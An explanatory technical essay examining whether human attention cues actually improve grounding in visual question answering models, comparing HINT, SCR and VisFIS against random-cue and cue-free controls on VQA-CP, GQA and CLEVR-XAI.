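Two models can reach the same score by getting different questions right. Human cues might raise scores through grounding and random cues through regularisation, with similar totals by chance. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues calculated the overlap between pairs of versions, which is the percentage of test questions that both got right or both got wrong.

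| Versions compared | Overlap, HINT | Overlap, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human cues and baseline | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| Human and irrelevant cues | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Human and fixed random cues | 90.9 | 89.3 |
| Human and variable random cues | 91.9 | 89.5 |
| Irrelevant and fixed random cues | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Irrelevant and variable random cues | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| Fixed and variable random cues | 96.9 | 96.7 |

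They conclude from the overlaps of around 90% that the versions don't work in fundamentally different ways. That is plausible, but the overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Two models that are each right about half the time would agree on about half the questions by chance, and even the untouched baseline agrees with HINT on 83.6%.

Comparing fixed with variable random cues gives a better baseline, since neither carries any information about the image. Those two versions of HINT disagree on 3.1% of the questions, while HINT with human cues and HINT with fixed random cues disagree on 9.1%, or about 20,000 questions. The overall scores are almost equal, so switching from random to human cues must have lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained. For SCR, the corresponding figures are 3.3% and 10.7%. The larger disagreement between human and random cues in both methods shows that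 the content of the cues influenced the models.

### Yes/no questions and open questions

The VQA datasets group questions by answer type into yes/no, number, and other, such as "What color is the couch?". The first three score columns below are for the VQA-CP v2 test set, and the last is for VQA v2, the in-distribution test.

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
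| UpDn baseline | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, variable random cues | 67.1 | 13.9 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
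| SCR, variable random cues | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 | 61.5 |

Almost all of the gain on VQA-CP v2 comes from yes/no questions. With human cues, HINT adds 24.1 points on these questions and SCR adds 29.2, while each adds less than a point on "other" questions. A mix of about 30% yes/no, 15% number and 55% other questions reproduces the overall scores to within 0.2 points in every row but one. Under this estimated mix, yes/no questions account for about 7 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain and nearly all of SCR's 9.0-point gain.

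HINT with human cues is the one row where the breakdown doesn't match the published overall score, giving about 47.8 instead of 48.2. If the breakdown is right, HINT scored slightly lower with human cues than with random ones.

A gain on yes/no questions is weak evidence of grounding. The answer "no" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP v2 training set and less common in the test set. UpDn scores 41.1 on these questions, worse than expected from random guessing. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that HINT and SCR weaken the tendency to answer "no", which raises the score whether or not the model uses the right part of the picture. Number questions also provide little evidence of grounding. Counting depends heavily on finding the right objects, yet HINT scores 13.8 with human cues and 13.8 or 13.9 with random ones.

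On the "other" questions, SCR scores 48.0 with human cues and 45.1 with either kind of random cue, a content effect of 2.9 points. On yes/no questions, the content effect is −4.4. Weighted by the estimated shares, human cues add about 1.6 points to overall accuracy through the "other" questions and subtract about 1.3 through yes/no questions, so the two effects nearly cancel. These differences don't show in the overall score, which is 49.1 for both versions.

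The 2.9-point difference seems far more likely to be real than due to chance. The same rough calculation as before, with about 120,000 "other" questions, gives a significance threshold of 0.4 points. The two random conditions were also trained separately, and both scored 45.1.

Still, the baseline, which uses no cues, scores 47.2 on these questions. Human cues raise that by only 0.8 points, while random cues lower it by 2.1, so most of the 2.9-point difference between them comes from the harm random cues do. Part of that harm may have little to do with where the cues point, because random cues may simply regularise SCR more strongly. Its training accuracy falls to 75.9 with human cues and to 70.0 with fixed random ones. Stronger regularisation can't easily explain the result for irrelevant cues, which leave training accuracy at 75.7 and still score 1.6 points below human cues on the "other"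 questions. Pointing at the right objects therefore probably matters somewhat here. HINT shows a weaker version of the same pattern, scoring 47.5 with human cues and 46.9 with random ones.

On VQA v2, every version scores below the baseline's 64.4. HINT scores 3.1 points below the baseline with human cues and 4.9 below with fixed random cues, so the content effect is 1.8 points even though the total gain is negative. SCR scores about the same with human and random cues, and 2.2 points lower with irrelevant cues. These losses occur when fine-tuning uses only the questions with cues. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned on the full VQA v2 training set, both methods improved slightly on the baseline.

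Overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2 shows no effect from the content of the cues. Content does have visible effects on one group of questions in that dataset and on VQA v2, but these effects don't produce the large gain that made HINT and SCR attractive.

### Did human cues improve grounding?

Accuracy is an indirect measure of grounding, so Shrestha and colleagues also measured it directly. They call their measure CPIG, for "correctly predicted but improperly grounded". For each correct answer, they find the image region to which that answer is most sensitive, and count the answer as improperly grounded if the region is not among the three that people's cues rank highest:

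$$\%\text{CPIG} = \frac{\text{correct answers with improper grounding}}{\text{all correct answers}} \times 100$$

Lower CPIG is better. If the most sensitive region were picked at random from the 36, it would be among the top three in 3 out of 36 cases, so CPIG would be about 92%. The researchers also computed the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores, as Selvaraju and colleagues had done. The correlations below are for models trained on VQA-CP v2.

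| Cues | CPIG, HINT | CPIG, SCR | Rank correlation, HINT | Rank correlation, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn baseline) | 71.56 | 81.28 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Human | 70.24 | 80.22 | 0.102 | 0.034 |
| Irrelevant | 79.51 | 84.30 | −0.005 | 0.058 |
| Fixed random | 75.22 | 86.67 | 0.051 | −0.025 |
| Variable random | 75.90 | 86.81 | 0.057 | −0.038 |

The HINT column uses human attention maps to define the relevant regions, while the SCR column uses written explanations, so the same kind of baseline model scores 71.56 in one column and 81.28 in the other.

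Human cues give the lowest CPIG for both methods, 5.0 points lower than fixed random cues for HINT and 6.5 points lower for SCR. So the cues' content does affect what the models are sensitive to, in the intended direction. But most of this difference again comes from the control cues raising CPIG, since human cues lower it by only 1.3 points for HINT and 1.1 for SCR compared with the baseline. Even with human cues, more than 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's are improperly grounded.

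There are two reasons to read these percentages cautiously. CPIG is strict because detected regions often overlap, so a region ranked fourth may cover much of the same object as the one ranked first and still count as a failure. The comparison with the baseline is also uneven, since CPIG covers only correct answers, and HINT and SCR answer many more yes/no questions correctly. If those extra correct answers come from a weaker bias toward "no", they may be poorly grounded and raise the overall CPIG percentage, even if grounding improved on questions the baseline also got right.

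Random cues produce roughly half of the increase in HINT's rank correlation that human cues produce. Human cues raise the correlation from 0.011 to 0.102, while random cues raise it to between 0.051 and 0.057. Selvaraju and colleagues had offered a rise in this correlation as direct evidence of better grounding, but it needs a random control as much as accuracy does.

For SCR, irrelevant cues give a higher correlation (0.058) than human cues (0.034). When the models are trained on VQA v2, human cues give the lowest correlation, −0.067, and variable random cues give the highest, 0.025. Shrestha and colleagues call the SCR results surprising and don't explain them. One possible reason is that the first term of SCR's loss, unlike HINT's ranking loss, requires only one listed object to rank highest, so it doesn't constrain the order of the remaining regions. A correlation over all 36 regions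 would then be a poor measure of whether SCR worked as intended. CPIG considers only the most sensitive region, which is closer to what SCR trains, and human cues score best on it.

Papers on grounding also often show pictures in which the model focuses on the right object. Shrestha and colleagues warn that such examples invite confirmation bias, and they found examples of every kind. For "What is the swimmer doing?", HINT correctly answered "surfing" after training on irrelevant or random cues, although its most sensitive regions didn't include the swimmer. For "Is the sport being played tennis or volleyball?", every version correctly answered "tennis", though none was most sensitive to a relevant region.

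### A second run with inverted cues

*Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the irrelevant-cue control. HINT scored 47.50 on VQA-CP v2 with human cues and 47.20 with inverted ones. The repeat was not fully independent, because Han and colleagues obtained the inverted result by running code released by Shrestha and colleagues. They also tested a third method, CSS-V, which creates extra training examples by masking objects in the image. It scored 57.91 with human cues and 58.05 with inverted ones.

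Their VQA v2 scores for HINT show a larger gap between human cues (63.38) and inverted ones (60.33), but it probably reflects the training data at least as much as the cues. The score for human cues is exactly what Selvaraju and colleagues had published after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The score for inverted cues is almost the same as the 60.3 that Shrestha and colleagues got from fine-tuning only on questions with cues.

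Han and colleagues were more critical of CPIG, which they found barely distinguishes between methods. In their version, which measures importance by attention, the share of correct answers with proper grounding was 44.27% for UpDn, 45.21% for HINT and 42.01% for HINT with inverted cues. They proposed subtracting from this share the share of wrong answers that are properly grounded, because a model that uses the relevant region should attend to it more often when its answer is right than when it is wrong.

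On this measure, HINT scores 10.34 with human cues, 2.90 with inverted cues and 3.91 without any. CSS-V drops from 11.44 to 6.45 when the cues are inverted. Human cues clearly beat both the baseline and the control, an advantage that was only weak under CPIG. This makes the accuracy result more striking, since inverting the cues removed all of HINT's apparent improvement in grounding but lowered its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by only 0.3 points.

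### Which models and settings the result covers

Selvaraju et al. and Wu and Mooney had treated their gains on VQA-CP as the main evidence that cues make a model better grounded. The gains don't support that conclusion for UpDn models trained with HINT or SCR, because the same training with meaningless cues produces the same overall score. Shrestha et al. go further and write that the methods are not working as intended. That is fair for accuracy but a little too strong for grounding, because human cues do better than the controls on CPIG.

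The experiment covers one architecture, two losses and one set of training settings, with cues for less than a tenth of the questions. The settings also differ from the original ones. Selvaraju and colleagues gave the ordinary loss ten times the weight of the ranking loss, whereas Shrestha and colleagues gave the ranking loss twice the weight of the ordinary one. Unless the two programs scale the ranking loss differently, its relative weight was twenty times as large in the control experiment. A heavy penalty might have a large effect whatever the cues are, leaving little room for their content to matter, so it would have been useful to repeat the controls with a lighter one.

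*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* points out that the researchers also did not check whether the regions given to the model contained the objects the cues were meant to mark. If the object detector missed or misidentified an object, even a perfect human cue would direct the model to the wrong information. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of human cues as HINT and SCR received them, which may be smaller than the benefit of accurate cues.

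The 8-point gain also does not carry over to every test with changed priors. The same paper trained UpDn with both methods on GQA-CP-large, which redistributes GQA's questions the way VQA-CP redistributes VQA's. With ordinary detected regions and real cues, HINT scored 41.77 and SCR scored 42.89 on the out-of-distribution test, both below the baseline's 43.18.

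## If the cue did not cause the gain, what did?

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as regularisation. On their account, the added penalty makes the model fit the training answers less closely, so it loses the training prior, such as a tendency to answer "no", along with other things it learned. Losing the prior raises the score on VQA-CP because the prior favours wrong answers there. If this is right, accuracy on the training questions should fall, the gain should come from questions where the prior matters most, and a penalty without any cue should work about as well. The gain should also vanish on test data with ordinary priors.

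### What happens to training accuracy

Training accuracy does fall. UpDn scores 84.0 on the training questions of VQA-CP v2. HINT with human cues lowers this to 73.9 and SCR to 75.9. With variable random cues, HINT scores 71.9 and SCR scores 69.6.

A lower training score doesn't prove that the model has forgotten a prior, because part of the score comes from memorising individual examples. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues held back 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions and trained UpDn on the rest. The model scored 64.7 on the held-back questions, which had the same priors but were new to it. So about 20 points of a training score of 84 may be memorisation, and a model could lose many of those points without getting worse at new questions.

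The in-distribution test on VQA v2 gives better evidence, since its questions are also new to the model. HINT and SCR did worse on it after training only on questions with cues, and the drop kept growing as fine-tuning went on. The models had therefore lost something that helps with new questions from the same distribution. The drop disappeared with fine-tuning on the full training set, so some of it may come from the narrow choice of questions.

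The drop in training accuracy is a poor predictor of the gain in test accuracy. On VQA-CP, SCR with human cues loses 8.1 points in training and gains 9.0 on the test. With variable random cues, it loses 14.4 and gains 9.1. A worse fit to the training data therefore doesn't fully explain the gain, which also depends on what the model stops fitting.

The selection of questions could also have contributed to the gain. Teney and colleagues noticed that the questions with human attention maps have an answer distribution closer to the VQA-CP test set's than the full training set has. Fine-tuning on these questions might pull a model towards the test answers regardless of the cues, and the random-cue controls can't rule this out because they use the same questions. However, the attention-alignment experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues used the same human maps and produced no gain on VQA-CP, so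 the selection was not enough by itself.

### Why forgetting a prior pays on VQA-CP

Suppose "no" is the right answer to 80% of the yes/no questions in training and 20% of those in the test. Three ways of answering without looking at the picture would then score as follows.

| Way of answering | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no", the majority answer in training | 80% | 20% |
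| Coin flip | 50% | 50% |
| Always "yes", the inverted prior | 20% | 80% |

A model that goes from always answering "no" to answering "yes" at random half the time gains 30 points on the test without learning anything about pictures. If it starts to prefer "yes", it gains up to 60. Its score in the training column drops, but a researcher who looks only at the test score won't notice.

The real dataset is close to this example. Agrawal and colleagues tested a baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question's type. It scored 64.42 on the yes/no questions of VQA v2 and 19.36 on those of VQA-CP v2. They write that the VQA-CP v2 score would ideally be zero, and they attribute the 19.36 to disagreement between annotators.

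This also explains why HINT's gain came almost entirely from yes/no questions. These have only two possible answers, so a model that stops giving the wrong one will give the right one. But a model that learns not to answer "white" to every question about colour still has to pick the correct answer from the other colours.

### High scores from random answers

Teney and colleagues showed that exploiting the reversal alone can produce high scores on yes/no and number questions. They sorted the questions into 65 types by their opening words, counted how often each answer occurred with each type in training, and answered the test questions by drawing at random from those frequencies. This scored 25.87 on yes/no questions. They then made the chance of drawing each answer inversely proportional to its training frequency. The score rose to 83.25 on yes/no questions and reached 49.30 on number questions,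 but was only 0.02 on "other" questions. The yes/no and number scores beat every published method in their comparison, although the procedure uses only the first few words of the question and never the image.

In the example above, inverting the frequencies would mean answering "yes" 80% of the time, which scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The real figure is higher, probably because many question types are more lopsided than 80 to 20 and because the scoring rule can give both "yes" and "no" full credit when annotators disagree. On VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common, random draws scored 65.55 on yes/no questions and inverted draws scored 64.11. The scoring rule therefore seems to raise the score for guessing on these questions from 50 to about 65.

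HINT's score of 65.2 on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP is thus about what guessing would produce. This doesn't prove that the model guesses, because it may recognise the answer in some pictures and still tend to answer "no" for the rest. But the score gives no reason to think that HINT made the model better at using the images.

In a second demonstration, Teney and colleagues trained an ordinary UpDn model and then, for every test question, replaced its highest-scoring answer with its second-highest. Accuracy rose from 43% to 82% on yes/no questions and from 12% to 28% on number questions, but fell from 44% to 22% on "other" questions. The yes/no score improved because the model's first choice was so often the answer favoured in training. On the 8,000 held-back questions, which have the same answer priors as the training set, the same change cut overall accuracy from 64.7% to 30.9%.

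### The same gain from a penalty without cues

The most direct test of Shrestha and colleagues' explanation is the zero-answer regulariser, an added loss term $\lambda\, BCE(P, \mathbf{0})$ that penalises confidence in any answer. The table compares it with the methods that use cues.

| Training | VQA-CP v2, training | VQA-CP v2, test | Yes/no | Other | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
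| UpDn baseline | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| Zero-answer regulariser, fixed 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |
| Zero-answer regulariser, all data | 75.7 | 48.2 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning with the regulariser on 1% of the training set, or about 4,400 questions, gives a test score of 48.9. That is above HINT with human cues and 0.2 points below SCR. Drawing a new 1% in every pass gives 48.5. On "other" questions, the regulariser scores 47.8, compared with 48.0 for SCR with human cues and 45.1 for SCR with random cues. These questions were the one place where human cues had clearly beaten random ones, but a model can score nearly as well on them without any cue content.

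The regulariser did not appear to improve grounding. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps fell from 0.011 to −0.105 with the fixed 1% of the data and to −0.075 with all of it.

It is less obvious why this penalty should weaken a prior. For one candidate answer, let $z$ be the raw number that the network computes, $p$ the score between 0 and 1 that it turns into, and $a$ the target. The slope of the combined loss is

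$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = (p - a) + \lambda p$$

and training lowers $z$ in proportion to this slope. Take $\lambda = 1$ and a model that has learned its yes/no training questions well, so that it gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The slope is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 for the right answer and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the wrong one. If "no" is right for 80% of the questions, the average slope is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for "no" and 0.32 for "yes". The penalty therefore pushes "no" down about twice as hard, simply because the model is more often confident in it.

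This pressure doesn't last. The regulariser amounts to halving every target. Without evidence from the picture, a model that had fully fitted the halved targets would score "no" at 0.4 and "yes" at 0.1, so it would still answer "no". The gain therefore probably depends on short fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues reported the result after the eighth pass, with a model that had already finished ordinary training. The formula suggests this dependence, but their experiment doesn't test it.

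An earlier method that used no cues produced a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) added a second classifier that predicts the answer from the question alone, and trained the question encoder to make this classifier fail. On VQA-CP v1, built from the original VQA dataset, the overall score rose from 37.87 to 45.69, with a gain of 35 points on yes/no questions and a loss of 16 on "other" questions. On held-out questions whose answers were distributed as in training, accuracy fell from 65.79 to 46.94.

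The gains were largest where the prior was strongest. About 90% of the training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "no", and the score on questions of this type rose from 16.75 to 93.41. The losses on open questions suggest that the model had also forgotten useful things about language. When asked which animal was in a picture, it answered "beach". Grand and Belinkov thought the high yes/no score, 77.64, showed that the model had to some degree learned to answer without priors. The inverted random draws make that harder to believe, since they scored 83.25 on the second version of the dataset without using the pictures.

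### Choosing settings on the test set

Researchers may exploit the reversed priors without meaning to. On VQA-CP, they usually use the test score to choose the loss weights and decide when to stop training. This tends to favor the settings that weaken the prior most effectively, because yes/no questions affect the overall score more than anything else does.

Wu and Mooney, for example, compared four weights for the first term of SCR's loss. A weight of 20 had the best overall score (47.8) and the best score on yes/no questions (67.9), but the worst on "other" questions (47.0). A weight of 5 had the worst overall score (46.6) but the best on "other" questions (47.9). Choosing by overall score therefore meant choosing the weight that did worst on the questions where guessing helps least.

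Teney and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect with their own regulariser. It pairs each question with an image from a different question and penalises the model for still favouring the correct answer, since the image no longer supports it. They trained the model with several weights on this penalty.

| Weight | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Other | Held-back VQA-CP training questions | VQA v2 after retraining |
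|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (UpDn) | 38.82 | 42.98 | 43.95 | 64.73 | 59.93 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 45.99 | 59.28 | 59.22 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 44.20 | 54.24 | 57.24 |

The heavier weight scores 4 points higher on the test set, but it does worse on "other" questions and loses more than 10 points on questions with the training priors. Such losses went unnoticed for so long because researchers usually checked in-distribution performance by retraining the method on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are roughly balanced and there is less of a prior to invert. Measured that way, the drop from the heavier weight is only 2.7 points (last column).

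Their main remedy is to test the same trained model on both distributions, which they did by holding back 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions. They also recommend judging methods only on "other" questions, tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method, and averaging results over several training runs when improvements are small. If a regulariser causes a gain, changing its weight should change the gain.

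Held-back training questions can expose a trade-off, but they aren't a sound basis for choosing the weight, because they share the training priors and so a model that keeps those priors scores better on them. Grand and Belinkov used held-back questions to decide when to stop training, but openly chose between models on the test set, because the held-back questions would have led them to regularise too little. It is better to use a validation set whose answers also differ from those in training. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) built one for GQA in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*

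### Tests where the priors are not reversed

If forgetting the prior were useful in general, it should also help on questions with unusual answers in ordinary data. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) describes such a test. The researchers kept the usual VQA v2 training and validation sets and searched the training set for simple rules that link words in the question and objects in the image to an answer. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. They found about 1.12 million rules, then selected the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer.

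UpDn scored 33.91 on these difficult questions. With the zero-answer regulariser it scored 33.26, and its accuracy on the whole validation set fell from 63.52 to 62.96. The random-image regulariser, which adds more than 15 points on VQA-CP, added half a point on the difficult questions. One reason is that VQA v2 has a weaker yes/no prior for the model to unlearn. Another is that most of the difficult questions are open-ended, so ruling out the usual answer doesn't identify the right one.

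Kervadec and colleagues found something similar on GQA when they scored rare and common answers separately. They defined rarity within narrow groups of questions, such as questions about objects on walls, and did not change the training data. UpDn scored 42.1 on rare answers and 49.1 on common ones. They then added Learned-Mixin, which during training combines the model with a predictor based only on which answers are common in each group. The predictor is meant to absorb the effect of answer frequency, and it is removed for the test. Learned-Mixin raises UpDn's score from 40.1 to 52.0 on VQA-CP v2, but on GQA it lowered the score to 32.2 on rare answers and 35.9 on common ones.

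Neither study tested HINT or SCR, so the evidence about those two methods is indirect. The explanation also fits less well on GQA-CP-large, where HINT and SCR both scored slightly below the baseline even though the priors change between training and test. Forgetting a prior apparently doesn't guarantee a gain even when the priors change, and a large gain may require something like VQA-CP's many lopsided yes/no questions.

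### Is "regularisation" the right word?

HINT and SCR regularise in the broad sense used so far. But a regularised model should usually also do better on new data of the same kind, because it memorises less. For example, training with randomly changed labels lowered a digit classifier's error on ordinary test images. HINT and SCR lowered accuracy on new questions from VQA v2 when they trained on the questions with cues, and so did the zero-answer regulariser.

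"Overfitting" here can mean relying on the training set's priors or memorising its examples, and a training curve from Grand and Belinkov separates the two. When they trained their baseline on VQA-CP v1, its test score began to worsen after about 2,000 steps, when it started to rely on the priors. Signs of memorisation, which show up on held-back questions with the same priors, appeared only after about 3,500 steps. Ordinary regularisation is a remedy for memorisation, but the gain on VQA-CP seems to come mostly from undoing the reliance on priors. Shrestha and colleagues describe the method's effect both as regularisation and as "forgetting the prior", and the second description is more exact. The difference matters for anyone who hopes to use the method elsewhere, because a prior is useful as long as it still holds.

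Some penalties on a model's outputs seem to help more widely. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven methods for reducing bias in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. One of them, spectral decoupling, penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs and a constant, so it resembles the zero-answer regulariser and needs no cues either. On the benchmark by Kervadec and colleagues, it raised the average of the scores on common and rare answers from 44.8 to 46.9. This gain comes from a single training run and is much smaller than the 8 or 9 points on VQA-CP, but it suggests that a cue-free penalty can help without a reversed prior. Random rewards, discussed later, also raise language models' scores and may need a different explanation.

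### What a grounded model should do

Shrestha and colleagues argue that a truly grounded model should improve on both the training and the test questions of VQA-CP, and none of the methods they tried did so. Requiring better training accuracy is too strict, since a grounded model might memorise less and score lower on questions it has already seen. A more reasonable requirement is that the same trained model gain on the test set and not lose much on new questions with the training priors. A small loss on those questions would be acceptable, because priors help when a picture is unclear. For example, "yellow" is a sensible guess for the colour of a banana, and a model that never guesses will sometimes get the answer wrong.

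Kervadec and colleagues showed what a model can achieve with perfect visual input by training one on the true list of objects in each GQA image instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, while ordinary models lost about 30 points on the rarest answers.

Selvaraju and colleagues claimed gains on both kinds of test for HINT, but the two scores come from separately trained models. Attention alignment also did nearly as well as HINT on VQA v2, so the small improvement there doesn't depend on HINT's penalty. To meet the standard, a HINT model trained on VQA-CP must keep its accuracy on held-back questions from the same training set, but neither Selvaraju and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues report that score.

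## Has any cue-based method beaten its random control?

VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) has beaten its random control. Ying and colleagues designed it in response to the negative result for HINT and SCR. It beat a cue-free baseline on three datasets when trained with real cues, but fell below that baseline when trained with random ones. The models trained on real cues also scored higher on new questions with the same priors as the training data, which forgetting a prior would not explain.

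The experiment also avoids some problems in the earlier ones. VisFIS and its baseline both train UpDn from scratch for 50 passes over the same questions, so neither gets an extra training stage. Between 92% and 99% of the training questions have a usable cue, compared with less than 10% for HINT and SCR. Ying and colleagues chose their settings on held-out questions with the same priors as the training set, so they could not favour settings that merely weaken those priors.

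### The four added objectives

VisFIS adds four terms to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. Three use only the thresholded marks (important or unimportant), and two of those three hide regions by overwriting their values with −1.

The sufficiency objective asks for the right answer from the important regions alone. If $x_e$ is the image with all the unimportant regions hidden, $f(x_e)$ the probabilities that the model then gives to the answers, and $y$ the right answer, the loss is

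$$L_{Suff} = CE(f(x_e),\ y)$$

where $CE$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one answer from a list.

The uncertainty objective does the reverse. It hides the important regions, which leaves an image $x_u$ with no evidence for any answer, and penalises the model for preferring one:

$$L_{Unc} = KL(U,\ f(x_u))$$

$U$ gives every answer the same probability, and $KL$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from $U$. With two possible answers, the penalty is 0.51 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and zero for an even split.

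The other two objectives work on sensitivities, as HINT and SCR do. Let $\tilde{e}$ be the list of the model's sensitivities to all the regions, scaled to length 1. The invariance objective pushes the sensitivity to unimportant regions towards zero:

$$L_{Inv} = \sum_{i\ \text{unimportant}} |\tilde{e}_i|$$

The alignment objective raises the cosine similarity between the human scores $e$ and the sensitivities $\tilde{e}$, which reaches 1 when the two lists are proportional:

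$$\cos(e, \tilde{e}) = \frac{e \cdot \tilde{e}}{\|e\|\,\|\tilde{e}\|}$$

In the earlier four-region example, people gave the regions scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's sensitivities were 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.55, regions A and B count as important, so the sufficiency objective hides C and D, and the uncertainty objective hides A and B. The invariance penalty is 0.91 and the cosine similarity is 0.68. If the sensitivities matched the human scores perfectly, the similarity would be 1, but the invariance penalty would still be 0.27 because people gave C and D small scores rather than zero. The invariance and similarity objectives therefore conflict slightly.

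For UpDn, every added term has a weight of 1.

### Results on three datasets

Ying and colleagues used the questions in VQA-HAT, about 101,000 training questions sampled from GQA, and CLEVR-XAI, which comes with exact outlines of the relevant objects. They built the out-of-distribution tests by grouping questions by their opening words and dividing each group 80/20 between the two sides of the split, which is milder than VQA-CP's all-or-nothing split. On VQA-HAT they scored only the "other" questions, as Teney and colleagues had recommended.

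They also trained LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of images and text. They tested it only on CLEVR-XAI because the pretraining data includes GQA and VQA. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy with 95% intervals.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | GQA, UpDn | VQA-HAT, UpDn | CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without cues | 36.80 ± 1.00 | 31.80 ± 0.64 | 28.76 ± 1.10 | 73.76 ± 0.72 |
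| Random masking without cues | 39.08 ± 0.80 | 31.65 ± 0.82 | 29.34 ± 1.03 | 73.52 ± 1.07 |
| HINT | 37.96 ± 1.00 | 31.99 ± 0.77 | 27.38 ± 1.27 | 74.56 ± 0.58 |
| SCR | 37.31 ± 0.86 | 31.61 ± 0.78 | 28.26 ± 1.15 | 73.97 ± 0.75 |
| VisFIS, real cues | 43.78 ± 1.11 | 34.88 ± 0.80 | 31.21 ± 1.28 | 74.83 ± 0.70 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28 ± 1.03 | 29.93 ± 0.89 | 27.51 ± 1.17 | 71.81 ± 1.34 |

Random masking uses the sufficiency objective but hides random regions, chosen anew each time. VisFIS with real cues is significantly better than both cue-free methods in every column. On CLEVR-XAI with UpDn, it beats random masking by 4.7 ± 1.4 points. The intervals come from resampling both the training runs and the test questions, so they include the variation between runs that the tests on HINT and SCR left out. A few intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, because the methods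 are tested on the same questions and so share much of the sampling error.

In-distribution accuracy also rises, from 71.37 to 72.82 on CLEVR-XAI, from 51.82 to 54.81 on GQA, and from 37.53 to 38.75 on VQA-HAT. With random cues, accuracy falls below the baseline on all three datasets.

HINT and SCR mostly show no gain here. With UpDn, HINT's best result is 1.2 points above the baseline on CLEVR-XAI, where random masking gains more, and both methods score below the baseline on VQA-HAT. The difference from VQA-CP is probably due in part to the milder split, which leaves less to gain from forgetting a prior. The choice of settings may explain some of the rest, since tuning on questions with the training priors led to a weight of only 0.001 for both methods with UpDn. LXMERT is a partial exception, because HINT gains 0.8 points with it and comes within 0.3 points of VisFIS. Ying and colleagues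 did not run HINT with random cues, so we can't tell whether the content of the cues caused that gain.

Unlike HINT's gain on VQA-CP, the gain from VisFIS can't come mainly from a weaker bias towards "no", because on VQA-HAT it is larger on the "other" questions (2.5 points) than on all questions (1.5 points).

However, real cues do not guarantee a gain. Ying and colleagues also tried an image-classification method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, which combines a sufficiency and an invariance objective but hides regions by shuffling their numbers. It scored 17.98 on VQA-HAT, almost 11 points below the baseline, even though it used the same human maps as VisFIS. Shuffling was also by far the worst of the five ways of hiding regions that Ying and colleagues compared.

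### How much of the gain comes from the cues?

The answer depends heavily on the control. The next table divides each gain using random masking and then using VisFIS with random cues.

| Dataset and model | Total gain | Generic effect, random masking | Content effect, random masking | Generic effect, random cues | Content effect, random cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | 6.98 | 2.28 | 4.70 | −3.52 | 10.50 |
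| GQA, UpDn | 3.08 | −0.15 | 3.23 | −1.87 | 4.95 |
| VQA-HAT, UpDn | 2.45 | 0.58 | 1.87 | −1.25 | 3.70 |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | 1.07 | −0.24 | 1.31 | −1.95 | 3.02 |

The content effect of 10.50 points is larger than the total gain because it includes the 3.52 points by which the random cues lowered the model's score. The content effect also exceeded the total gain with the inverted face maps of Boyd and colleagues, for the same reason.

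Suppose the question is "What color is the cube?", the answer is "red", and the random cue marks the cube as unimportant. The sufficiency objective trains the model to answer "red" with the cube hidden, and the uncertainty objective trains it to be unsure with the cube visible. This would happen to about 85% of objects in CLEVR-XAI if the random scores were uniform, as they were in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues. A random ranking in HINT causes no such contradiction because HINT never hides anything.

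The settings also favour the real cues. In the code Ying and colleagues released, switching to random cues changes only one option in the training script. They tuned the loss weights on CLEVR-XAI and report no separate tuning for random cues. Such tuning could have brought the control at least close to the baseline by shrinking the weights of the added loss terms towards zero. The content effect on CLEVR-XAI would then have been at most about 7 points.

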